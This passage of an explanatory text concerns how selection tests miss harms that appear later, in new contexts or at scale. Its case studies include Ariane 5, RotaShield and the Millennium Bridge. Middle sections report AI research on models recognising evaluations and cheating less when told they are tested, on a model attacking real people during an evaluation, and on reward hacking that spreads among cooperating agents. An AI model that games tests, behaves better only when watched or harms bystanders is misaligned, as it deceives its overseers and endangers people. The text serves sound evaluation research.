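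Now suppose the company made all 10,000 test trips on dry roads and saw 20 failures. The failure rate in use is 0.12% plus 40% of the unknown failure rate on ice, so it could be anywhere from 0.12% to just over 40%. A million more dry trips would make the 0.12% more precise but wouldn't help the company estimate the rate on ice. It can do that only by testing on ice or by knowing enough about brakes to predict how they will perform there.

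To reweight, the company must also have recorded which test trips were icy and know how often its customers drive on ice. The icy test trips must also be like customers' icy trips. If the engineers fitted new tyres before every test, they have no data on how the car handles ice with worn tyres. Ice and worn tyres are fairly easy to think of. A selector is worse off when nobody has realised that a difference between the test and the use matters, as when a company tests a chatbot mainly on schoolwork and people ask it for personal advice.

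### A circuit bred on one piece of silicon

Selection can produce candidates that depend on features of the test that the selector never considered. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes breeding an electronic circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire and reprogram. Thompson used a 10 by 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

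The task is easy with a clock to time the incoming signal, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task could not be done under these conditions. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones takes about 100,000 times longer.

Thompson's program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how far its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The program then bred the next 50 strings from the higher scorers. In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant five volts whatever the tone. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched between zero and five volts with no visible errors. Thompson ran the program to about generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, and saw no further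 change.

Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32. A few of these had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. He thought such cells probably influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

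The circuit had no clock, so its only measure of time was how quickly its components responded, which changes with temperature. Its cells were probably not doing logic. But the output looked digital, because the scoring rewarded a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. A selector who looked only at the output would have believed that it was an ordinary digital circuit and would work on any chip of the same model in any normal room.

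The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output flickered for one of the two tones.

Thompson also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, since no two chips have exactly the same electrical delays. In this experiment he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip rather than to a second chip. The best circuit scored about 7% worse there, so its performance depended partly on the patch of silicon it used. Another of the 50 circuits was within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

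The program had bred the circuit on only two tones, but it also worked far outside those test conditions, giving a steady five volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady zero for any below 1.6 kHz. Yet it worked poorly on a cool evening. The selector could not have learned of this difference from the circuit's perfect score, and would have had to test it with new tones and at cooler temperatures, or understand how it kept time.

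Thompson proposed to test each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and with different supply voltages. Selection would then favour circuits that worked in all these conditions. In the braking example, the equivalent would be to include ice in the test. He warned that this might not work, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. The test also covers only the kinds of variation that someone has thought of.

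### Ariane 5 flight 501

People who design a system themselves can make the same mistake. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its engine ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 measured its position and movement with two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby. Their design, and especially their software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4. Reusing the software seemed sound because it had a good record in flight, and any change to working software can introduce new faults.

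One part of this software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the number from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number was too big and the conversion failed. The specification required the computer to shut down after any error of this kind, so it did. The standby unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit had sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the airflow tore the rocket apart.

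On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not get near the limit in the time available. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk, but protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, having reasoned that these values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

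The calculation helped to align the system before lift-off and was not needed in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the rocket's inertial reference systems with its own countdown and trajectory, although the systems had passed rigorous environmental tests, some under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 would impose. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the systems' requirements. Engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights many times, but with software models in place of the two real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in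 1992, partly because they considered the units already proven and partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests and a record on Ariane 4 had proved the units for Ariane 5.

Engineers could have run the missing test by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals based on the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. After the accident, a computer simulation using the actual trajectory reproduced the whole failure.

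The effect was therefore observable but overlooked. Each successful Ariane 4 flight added to people's confidence in the software without adding any evidence about how it would behave on a faster trajectory. The backup unit did not help, because a backup protects against random faults in one unit, and both units flew the same trajectory.

### When a model can recognise the test

An AI model may recognize signs that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and act differently as a result. An inertial reference system, by contrast, responds to its input signals in the same way whether they come from a rocket or a test bench. The company in the braking example could add ice to its test, but a developer cannot simply add the situation in which nobody is testing the model. Making tests more like real use can still narrow the gap between how the model behaves in tests and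 how it behaves in use.

Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

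*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains Anthropic's stricter measure. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not conflict.

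Models from more than one company have this ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

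### What recognition rates imply about behaviour

A rate of 96% sounds alarming, but by itself it reveals nothing about how the model behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the selector will observe misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

of them. If it seldom suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be close to 10%. But if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the test result is accurate even at a recognition rate of 100%. The recognition rate is a weight, like the share of trips on ice. The selector also needs to know how much the behaviour differs between the two situations.

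At a recognition rate of 96%, only 40 of 1,000 runs contain no stated suspicion of a test. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could still be as high as about 7%. Even those 40 may not resemble real use, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it had recognised the test during the task. The 96% could also overstate the problem, since a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't.

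Experiments that vary what a model is told come closer to providing the missing number. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour".

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
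| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A selector who always included that line would have thought Fable 5.2 about five times as honest on this task as it was without the line. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. The 34% is also not an estimate of cheating in ordinary use, since few ordinary tasks are designed to tempt a model to cheat.

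OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It studied how AI agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Correct and incorrect statements of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions, while merely stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

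This may help to reconcile the two studies. In the added line, peralice announced a test and also said that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

Other research is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and others found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. It also reports that Knecht and others found in 2026 that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 25 models, in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they appeared to be observed. A model can recognise a test without changing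 its behaviour much in response.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the mistake cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

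Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight if the model recognised the test, because a selector cannot tell how much of the behaviour the test produced. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. This was cautious, but it left the selector with less evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) did reach a judgement, but listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed, and that some misalignment confined to particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

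Developers can at least deal with the ordinary differences between tests and use. OpenAI has argued that a test should match the mix and length of the tasks a model does in practice. After incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, the company stopped using the model internally and built new tests from the observed failures. It found that improvements on these tests carried over to safer behaviour in use. This method follows the braking example, with the weights taken from real use, but OpenAI could build the tests only because the failures had already happened.

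### A changed context or a changed candidate

When a candidate does worse in use than in testing, either the context or the candidate may have changed. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 kept working on Ariane 4, so the context had changed. Thompson's experiment included both kinds of change. Moving the same 1,800 bits to another region of the chip changed the context. The 100 further generations then produced different circuits, and when Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the new best circuit scored worse there.

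By repeating the original test, a selector can often tell whether the candidate or its context has changed. If the candidate does as well as before, the context has changed. If a developer has retrained a model, or a user has altered an open-weight one, the old results came from a different model, and a selector has no reason to expect the new one to match them.

With AI products, whether a change counts as a change to the candidate or to its context can depend on what the selector chose. When OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce flattery, the model's weights stayed the same. The rewrite counts as a change of context if the selector chose only the model, but as a change to the candidate if they chose the whole product.

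If a candidate fails only in a new context, the selector may be able to keep it and restrict where people use it, provided they know its limits. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to state the conditions under which the equipment works, and concluded that such a statement would have shown that Ariane 5's trajectory fell outside them. If the candidate has changed, the previous version's limits may no longer apply, and the selector needs new evidence.

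## Effects that appear only with many uses or many copies

A test can last long enough, measure the right outcome and match the conditions of use, yet still miss a harm because the test covers too few uses or copies. For example, a developer may try a chatbot on a few thousand prompts before users send it billions.

Wider use can bring out two kinds of harm. A *rare harm* has the same small chance of happening at every use, so it becomes likely only after many uses. An example is a vaccine that injures one child in 10,000. An *interaction harm* arises when copies or users affect one another. A crowd crush is an example, because a person walking through a gate alone won't be crushed, however many times they do it.

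### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a harm happens with probability p at each use, independently of the other uses. The chance that n tests all go well is (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, a selector can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible, which by convention means less than 5% likely. That limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

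p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three* in statistics, a selector who sees no instance of a harm in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 3 uses in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would cause the harm 300,000 times.

The figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the tests do little to distinguish zero harms from some very large numbers of them. If the harm happened once in 10,000 uses, a billion uses would cause 100,000 harms, yet 10,000 tests would still have a 37% chance of finding none.

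A selector can also use the rule to decide how many tests to run. They need 3 million tests without a harm to be confident of fewer than 1,000 harms in a billion uses, and 3 billion, three times as many tests as uses, to be confident of fewer than one. Simply counting harms in tests therefore works for harms that people can tolerate occasionally, but it is impractical for a harm that must never happen.

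The same reasoning gave the earlier limit of about 7% for a model that behaved well in 40 runs. It also implies a detection limit for simulated deployment, in which developers replay past conversations with a new model.

All this assumes that a single case is enough to reveal the harm. But many harms also happen without the candidate, so the selector has to notice an increase in how often they happen, which can take a much larger test.

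### The RotaShield vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Before there was a vaccine, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. RotaShield prevented about 80% of severe illness.

Of the roughly 10,000 infants who had received RotaShield in trials, a few developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The condition can be fatal if untreated. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk and that the excess was not statistically significant. Wyeth nevertheless listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible adverse event, and officials set up a search for it in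 the national database of reports from doctors and parents.

By July 1999 the database held 15 reports, and officials suspended vaccination. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October. By then, doctors had confirmed 101 cases. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the risk at about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, while *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a range of one in 4,670 to one in 9,474.

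The trials had little chance of establishing a risk that small. Intussusception normally affects 18 to 56 of every 100,000 American infants in their first year, so researchers who watched 10,000 unvaccinated infants for a year would expect two to six cases. The vaccine would add about one case, which is too few to distinguish reliably from chance variation.

Looking only at the days of highest risk would have helped. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* reports that the risk was more than 30 times the normal level between the third and seventh day after the first dose. A group of 10,000 unvaccinated infants would normally have fewer than 0.1 cases in those five days, so even two cases among as many vaccinated infants would stand out. But researchers learned which days these were from cases that occurred after approval. Even if they had known earlier, a trial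 of 10,000 vaccinated infants would have had a 37% chance of containing no extra cases. By the rule of three, they would have needed 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one.

RotaTeq and Rotarix, the two vaccines that replaced RotaShield, each went through a safety trial of more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that these trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's. But later use in some high- and middle-income countries revealed one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 infants vaccinated in each trial would have had less than one extra case between them, too few for the trial to detect.

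The remaining risk may be worth accepting, since the World Health Organization recommends both vaccines and rotavirus is far more dangerous. But after the withdrawal, new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach the market, which held back efforts against a disease that killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. Requiring larger trials protects people from rare harms but also delays their access to a useful candidate.

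### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A developer can give a language model the same prompt thousands of times, whereas a doctor can give a child a first dose only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this repetition to learn more from a small test than the rule of three allows.

An ordinary test records one answer to each prompt as harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a given behaviour. Suppose a model refuses one dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999 times in a million. Testing each request once would almost certainly produce two refusals, even though the first request is a thousand times as likely to get a harmful answer.

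The worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase tends to shrink the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by roughly the same factor. In the invented example below, the logarithm halves each time, so its size goes from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and one half.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
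| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would see nothing wrong about 98% of the time. The measured probabilities nevertheless point to serious trouble at 100,000 prompts. (A tester can measure something as small as 1 in 100 million because a language model calculates a probability for every word it might produce next, so nobody has to wait for the answer to appear.)

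Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They extend this line to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of once-in-a-century floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

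They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 prompts, 72% were. Some errors were much larger, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimates are the errors that would lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

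Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but the sentence is only one of many ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained the key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

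The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in use, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal, or users who find new things to do with the model. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, which is plausible but untested.

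The tester also has to define the behaviour beforehand. A developer can forecast how often a model will give out instructions for making a poison, but not how often it will do something harmful that nobody has thought of. Within those limits, the method improves on counting failures because it can distinguish between two models that have both passed every test.

### When copies affect one another

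A rare harm has the same chance of occurring at every use, so more testing reveals it. The chance of an interaction harm depends on how many other copies or users are present. If p(N) is the chance of harm to each of N copies running together, a million tests of one copy at a time measure p(1) very precisely but provide no estimate of p(1,000). To find an interaction harm, a tester has to bring the copies together or imitate the others' effect.

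### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which designed the bridge, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, up to 2,000 at a time. When the bridge was crowded, it swayed sideways until many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The authorities closed the bridge on 12 June.

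No single walker could have revealed the problem, because each person pushes sideways only slightly, and on a steady deck many people's pushes to the left and right should roughly cancel out.

Pedestrians' sideways pushes on a bridge stop cancelling out once the deck moves. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, explain this with two people who put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other equally hard to the right. If the deck then shifts left, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. On average, the difference pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving.

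Arup's engineers measured this effect in crowd tests on the closed bridge, beginning with 100 people in July 2000. They found that the average sideways force F from each walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity V:

F = K × V

where K is a constant. Every structure also has some damping, which drains energy from its movements and makes them die away. A force that grows with velocity, and acts in the same direction, cancels part of the damping. If c is the bridge's own damping and each walker cancels an amount k, then N walkers leave c − Nk, which reaches zero at the critical number

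N = c/k

Suppose a bridge has 100 units of damping and each walker cancels 0.6 units. With 100 walkers, 40 units remain, and with 160 walkers, 4 remain, so any sway still dies away. With 170 walkers the damping is −2, and the slightest sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) gives the critical number for the Millennium Bridge as about 165. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) calculated 73 for one pattern of swaying, on the worst-case assumption that people's average pace matched the bridge's rhythm. Both numbers are far below the 2,000 people on the bridge on opening day.

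Belykh and colleagues argue that the bridge's swaying causes people to walk in step. For years the usual explanation, which the Arup engineers also give, was that walking in step caused the swaying. In the most definitive study that Belykh's team found, of a bridge in Japan, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the movement. A tester who relied on the usual explanation would wrongly conclude that a crowd of people walking at different paces is safe.

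A small test can warn of an interaction harm if the tester knows which quantity to measure. A bridge's damping falls steadily as people are added, so an engineer who measured it with 50 walkers and again with 100 could extend the line to zero and predict the critical number of walkers without reaching it. Ingenia concludes that a bridge's good behaviour below the critical number is no guide to its behaviour above it, but this is true only of behaviour a pedestrian would notice.

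The effect had been reported before the bridge opened. Demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges on which crowds have caused sideways movement, with reports going back to 1972. But few bridge engineers knew of these cases, and nobody had measured the force. A test with a few hundred volunteers could have revealed the swaying before the opening.

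The engineers considered making the bridge stiffer, so that it would sway too fast for walkers to drive it. That meant tripling its lowest sideways frequency, which would have taken nine times the stiffness, and more with the weight of the added steel. They instead cured the swaying by adding damping, mainly with 37 devices that resist movement by forcing fluid through a narrow gap. They designed for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the peak on opening day. Above about 1.8, people are too tightly packed to walk properly and push less, so the design also covers denser crowds. The Hindu reports that the bridge's owners raised over £5 million for the work and puts the total at 91 dampers, including others that guard against vertical movement.

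### The maize blight of 1970

Hybrid maize yields more than ordinary varieties. To produce its seed, companies grow two different lines together and let one pollinate the other. The line that bears the seed must not pollinate itself, so workers traditionally pulled off its tassels, which carry the pollen. *Speed breeding accelerates the conversion of waxy maize inbreds* notes that this takes a lot of labour and can reduce the line's seed yield by up to 40%.

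Maize plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm produce no viable pollen, so breeders don't have to remove their tassels. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its mother. Seed companies used the Texas type widely from the early 1960s. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90% of American maize carried it, according to Bauer in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

The gene that made the plants sterile also made them susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease until then. The new race appeared in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969. In 1970, wind and damp weather helped it spread from Florida in late February to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of the forecast 4.8 billion, a loss of about 15%, though drought caused some of the loss. Bruns (2017),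 in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1 billion at the time.

Part of this was an effect of context. Even a single Texas-type plant would have fallen ill if exposed to the new fungus, so a tester could have found the weakness on a small scale. The size of the disaster was an effect of scale. If a share s of the crop is susceptible and the disease destroys a share d of those plants, the loss is s × d. With s at 87%, a 15% loss means d was about 17%. If only 10% of the crop had carried Texas cytoplasm, the same d would have destroyed 1.7% of the harvest, and d would probably have been smaller too, because most spores would have landed on resistant plants and produced no new spores.

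The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* says that planting one uniform crop over a large area helps new strains of a disease evolve, since a strain that can attack one plant can attack them all. By choosing the same cytoplasm, seed companies made it easier for such strains to evolve.

Whether breeders should have known better is disputed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a sensible improvement, not a grievous error. This view is supported by the fact that breeders could not test plants against a fungus that was absent from their fields. But Bruns writes that researchers had discovered the mutation in the Philippines in 1961, years before it reached the United States. In the spring of 1970, when farmers were already about to plant, the plant scientist Art Hooker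 warned that, for all the different hybrids on sale, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform" (reprinted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*).

The defence is fair about the fungus, but weaker about uniformity. Nobody had to predict this disease to see that plants with the same cytoplasm would share its weaknesses. Keeping half the crop on ordinary cytoplasm would have limited the loss from any such weakness, though it would have required more detasseling. But no single company could make that decision. Each chose a good seed, and its field trials could not measure how much of the national crop carried Texas cytoplasm.

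### Cheating among AI agents

Copies of an AI model are more alike than the plants in any maize crop, and developers increasingly run them in teams, where they read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether misbehaviour spreads between them. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

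Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a good score.

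Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, rather than to the number of agents. When lone agents received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

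Seeing a teammate's work did affect whether agents cheated. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, it rose to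 only 12%.

On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. Team size alone had no visible effect, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it remains unclear how often one would arise in ordinary use.

If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one of 256 agents does so is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A harm that is rare in one copy is then very likely to occur somewhere in the group, and interaction can spread it to the other copies.

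Testing models alone can also mislead a selector about which one to choose. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%, a gap that could be due to chance. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and Terra 58%. A selector who saw only the first pair of figures would have leaned towards GPT-4.1, which cheated much more than Terra after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating is therefore not inevitable, and a selector who tests for it can avoid models that are prone to it.

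### Testing the whole system

Many of Vaid's experiments used one live agent and a planted record of its teammates' work. Arup's engineers similarly asked people to walk over moving platforms in a laboratory, where a machine supplied the motion a crowd would have caused. Testing one copy can therefore reveal harm from interactions between copies if the tester simulates the others. This takes far fewer resources than assembling the whole group, but the tester has to know how the copies affect one another, just as the engineers had to know about sideways swaying to have a reason to move the platform.

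Otherwise, the tester has to assemble the real system and watch it, much as poultry breeders have selected hens by the performance of the whole group. The sample size is then the number of systems, not the number of copies in them. Vaid's study therefore had a sample of 12 networks, although they contained over 3,000 positions for agents. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links between them were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to tell whether that difference was real.

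The rule of three applies to whole systems as well as to single uses. If none of 12 networks showed a particular collective failure, it could still occur in as many as 22% of such networks. To lower that limit to 1%, a tester would need about 300 networks without the failure, or 76,800 agents.

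## Whether stronger selection makes late harm worse

When the candidates that look best early tend to do the most harm later, a selector who compares many candidates ends up with more late harm than one who compares few. The chosen candidate can then turn out worse in the long run than one picked at random. If selection merely missed late consequences, the two would turn out about equally well on average.

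### The best of N candidates

In the model V = S + L, S is the value that shows by the time of selection and L is the value that shows later. Suppose that both are normally distributed among the candidates, with means of zero, standard deviations σ_S and σ_L, and correlation ρ. A candidate whose S is one standard deviation above average then has an L that is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average, or below average if ρ is negative.

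The selector looks at N candidates and takes the one with the highest S. On average the winner's S is m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Its expected late value is

ρ × σ_L × m_N

and its expected full value is

(σ_S + ρ × σ_L) × m_N

Let σ_S be 1 and σ_L be 4, so late effects vary four times as much as early ones. Each cell below gives the winner's expected full value, with its expected late value in brackets.

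| ρ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.31 (−1.85) | −0.50 (−3.01) | −0.65 (−3.89) |
| −0.1 | 0.92 (−0.62) | 1.51 (−1.00) | 1.94 (−1.30) |
| 0 | 1.54 (0) | 2.51 (0) | 3.24 (0) |
| +0.3 | 3.39 (1.85) | 5.52 (3.01) | 7.13 (3.89) |

When ρ is −0.3, the full value is −0.2 × m_N, so widening the search always makes the result worse, and the selector would do better on average by choosing at random. Selection does not change L on average when ρ is zero, and it improves late effects when ρ is positive, even though nobody has seen them yet.

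Searching more widely makes late harm worse whenever ρ is negative, but it makes the overall result worse only if ρ is below −σ_S/σ_L, which is −0.25 here. In the row for −0.1, late harm grows with the search, but the early benefit grows faster, so the overall result still improves.

A selector would have trouble noticing the problem from experience. Even in the worst cell of the table, the winner's late value has a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the winner still beats an average candidate about 43% of the time.

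The model assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one population, that the selector measures S exactly, and that the same straight line relates S to L for extreme and ordinary candidates. The last assumption is the weakest, because the best of 1,000 candidates is unusual and the line could bend either way at that extreme. The bell curve may also understate how often catastrophes happen. The model covers only one round of selection, in which going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than going from 10 to 100. Breeders select again in every generation, starting from the previous winners, so the shifts add up over generations.

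### Disappointment without any link

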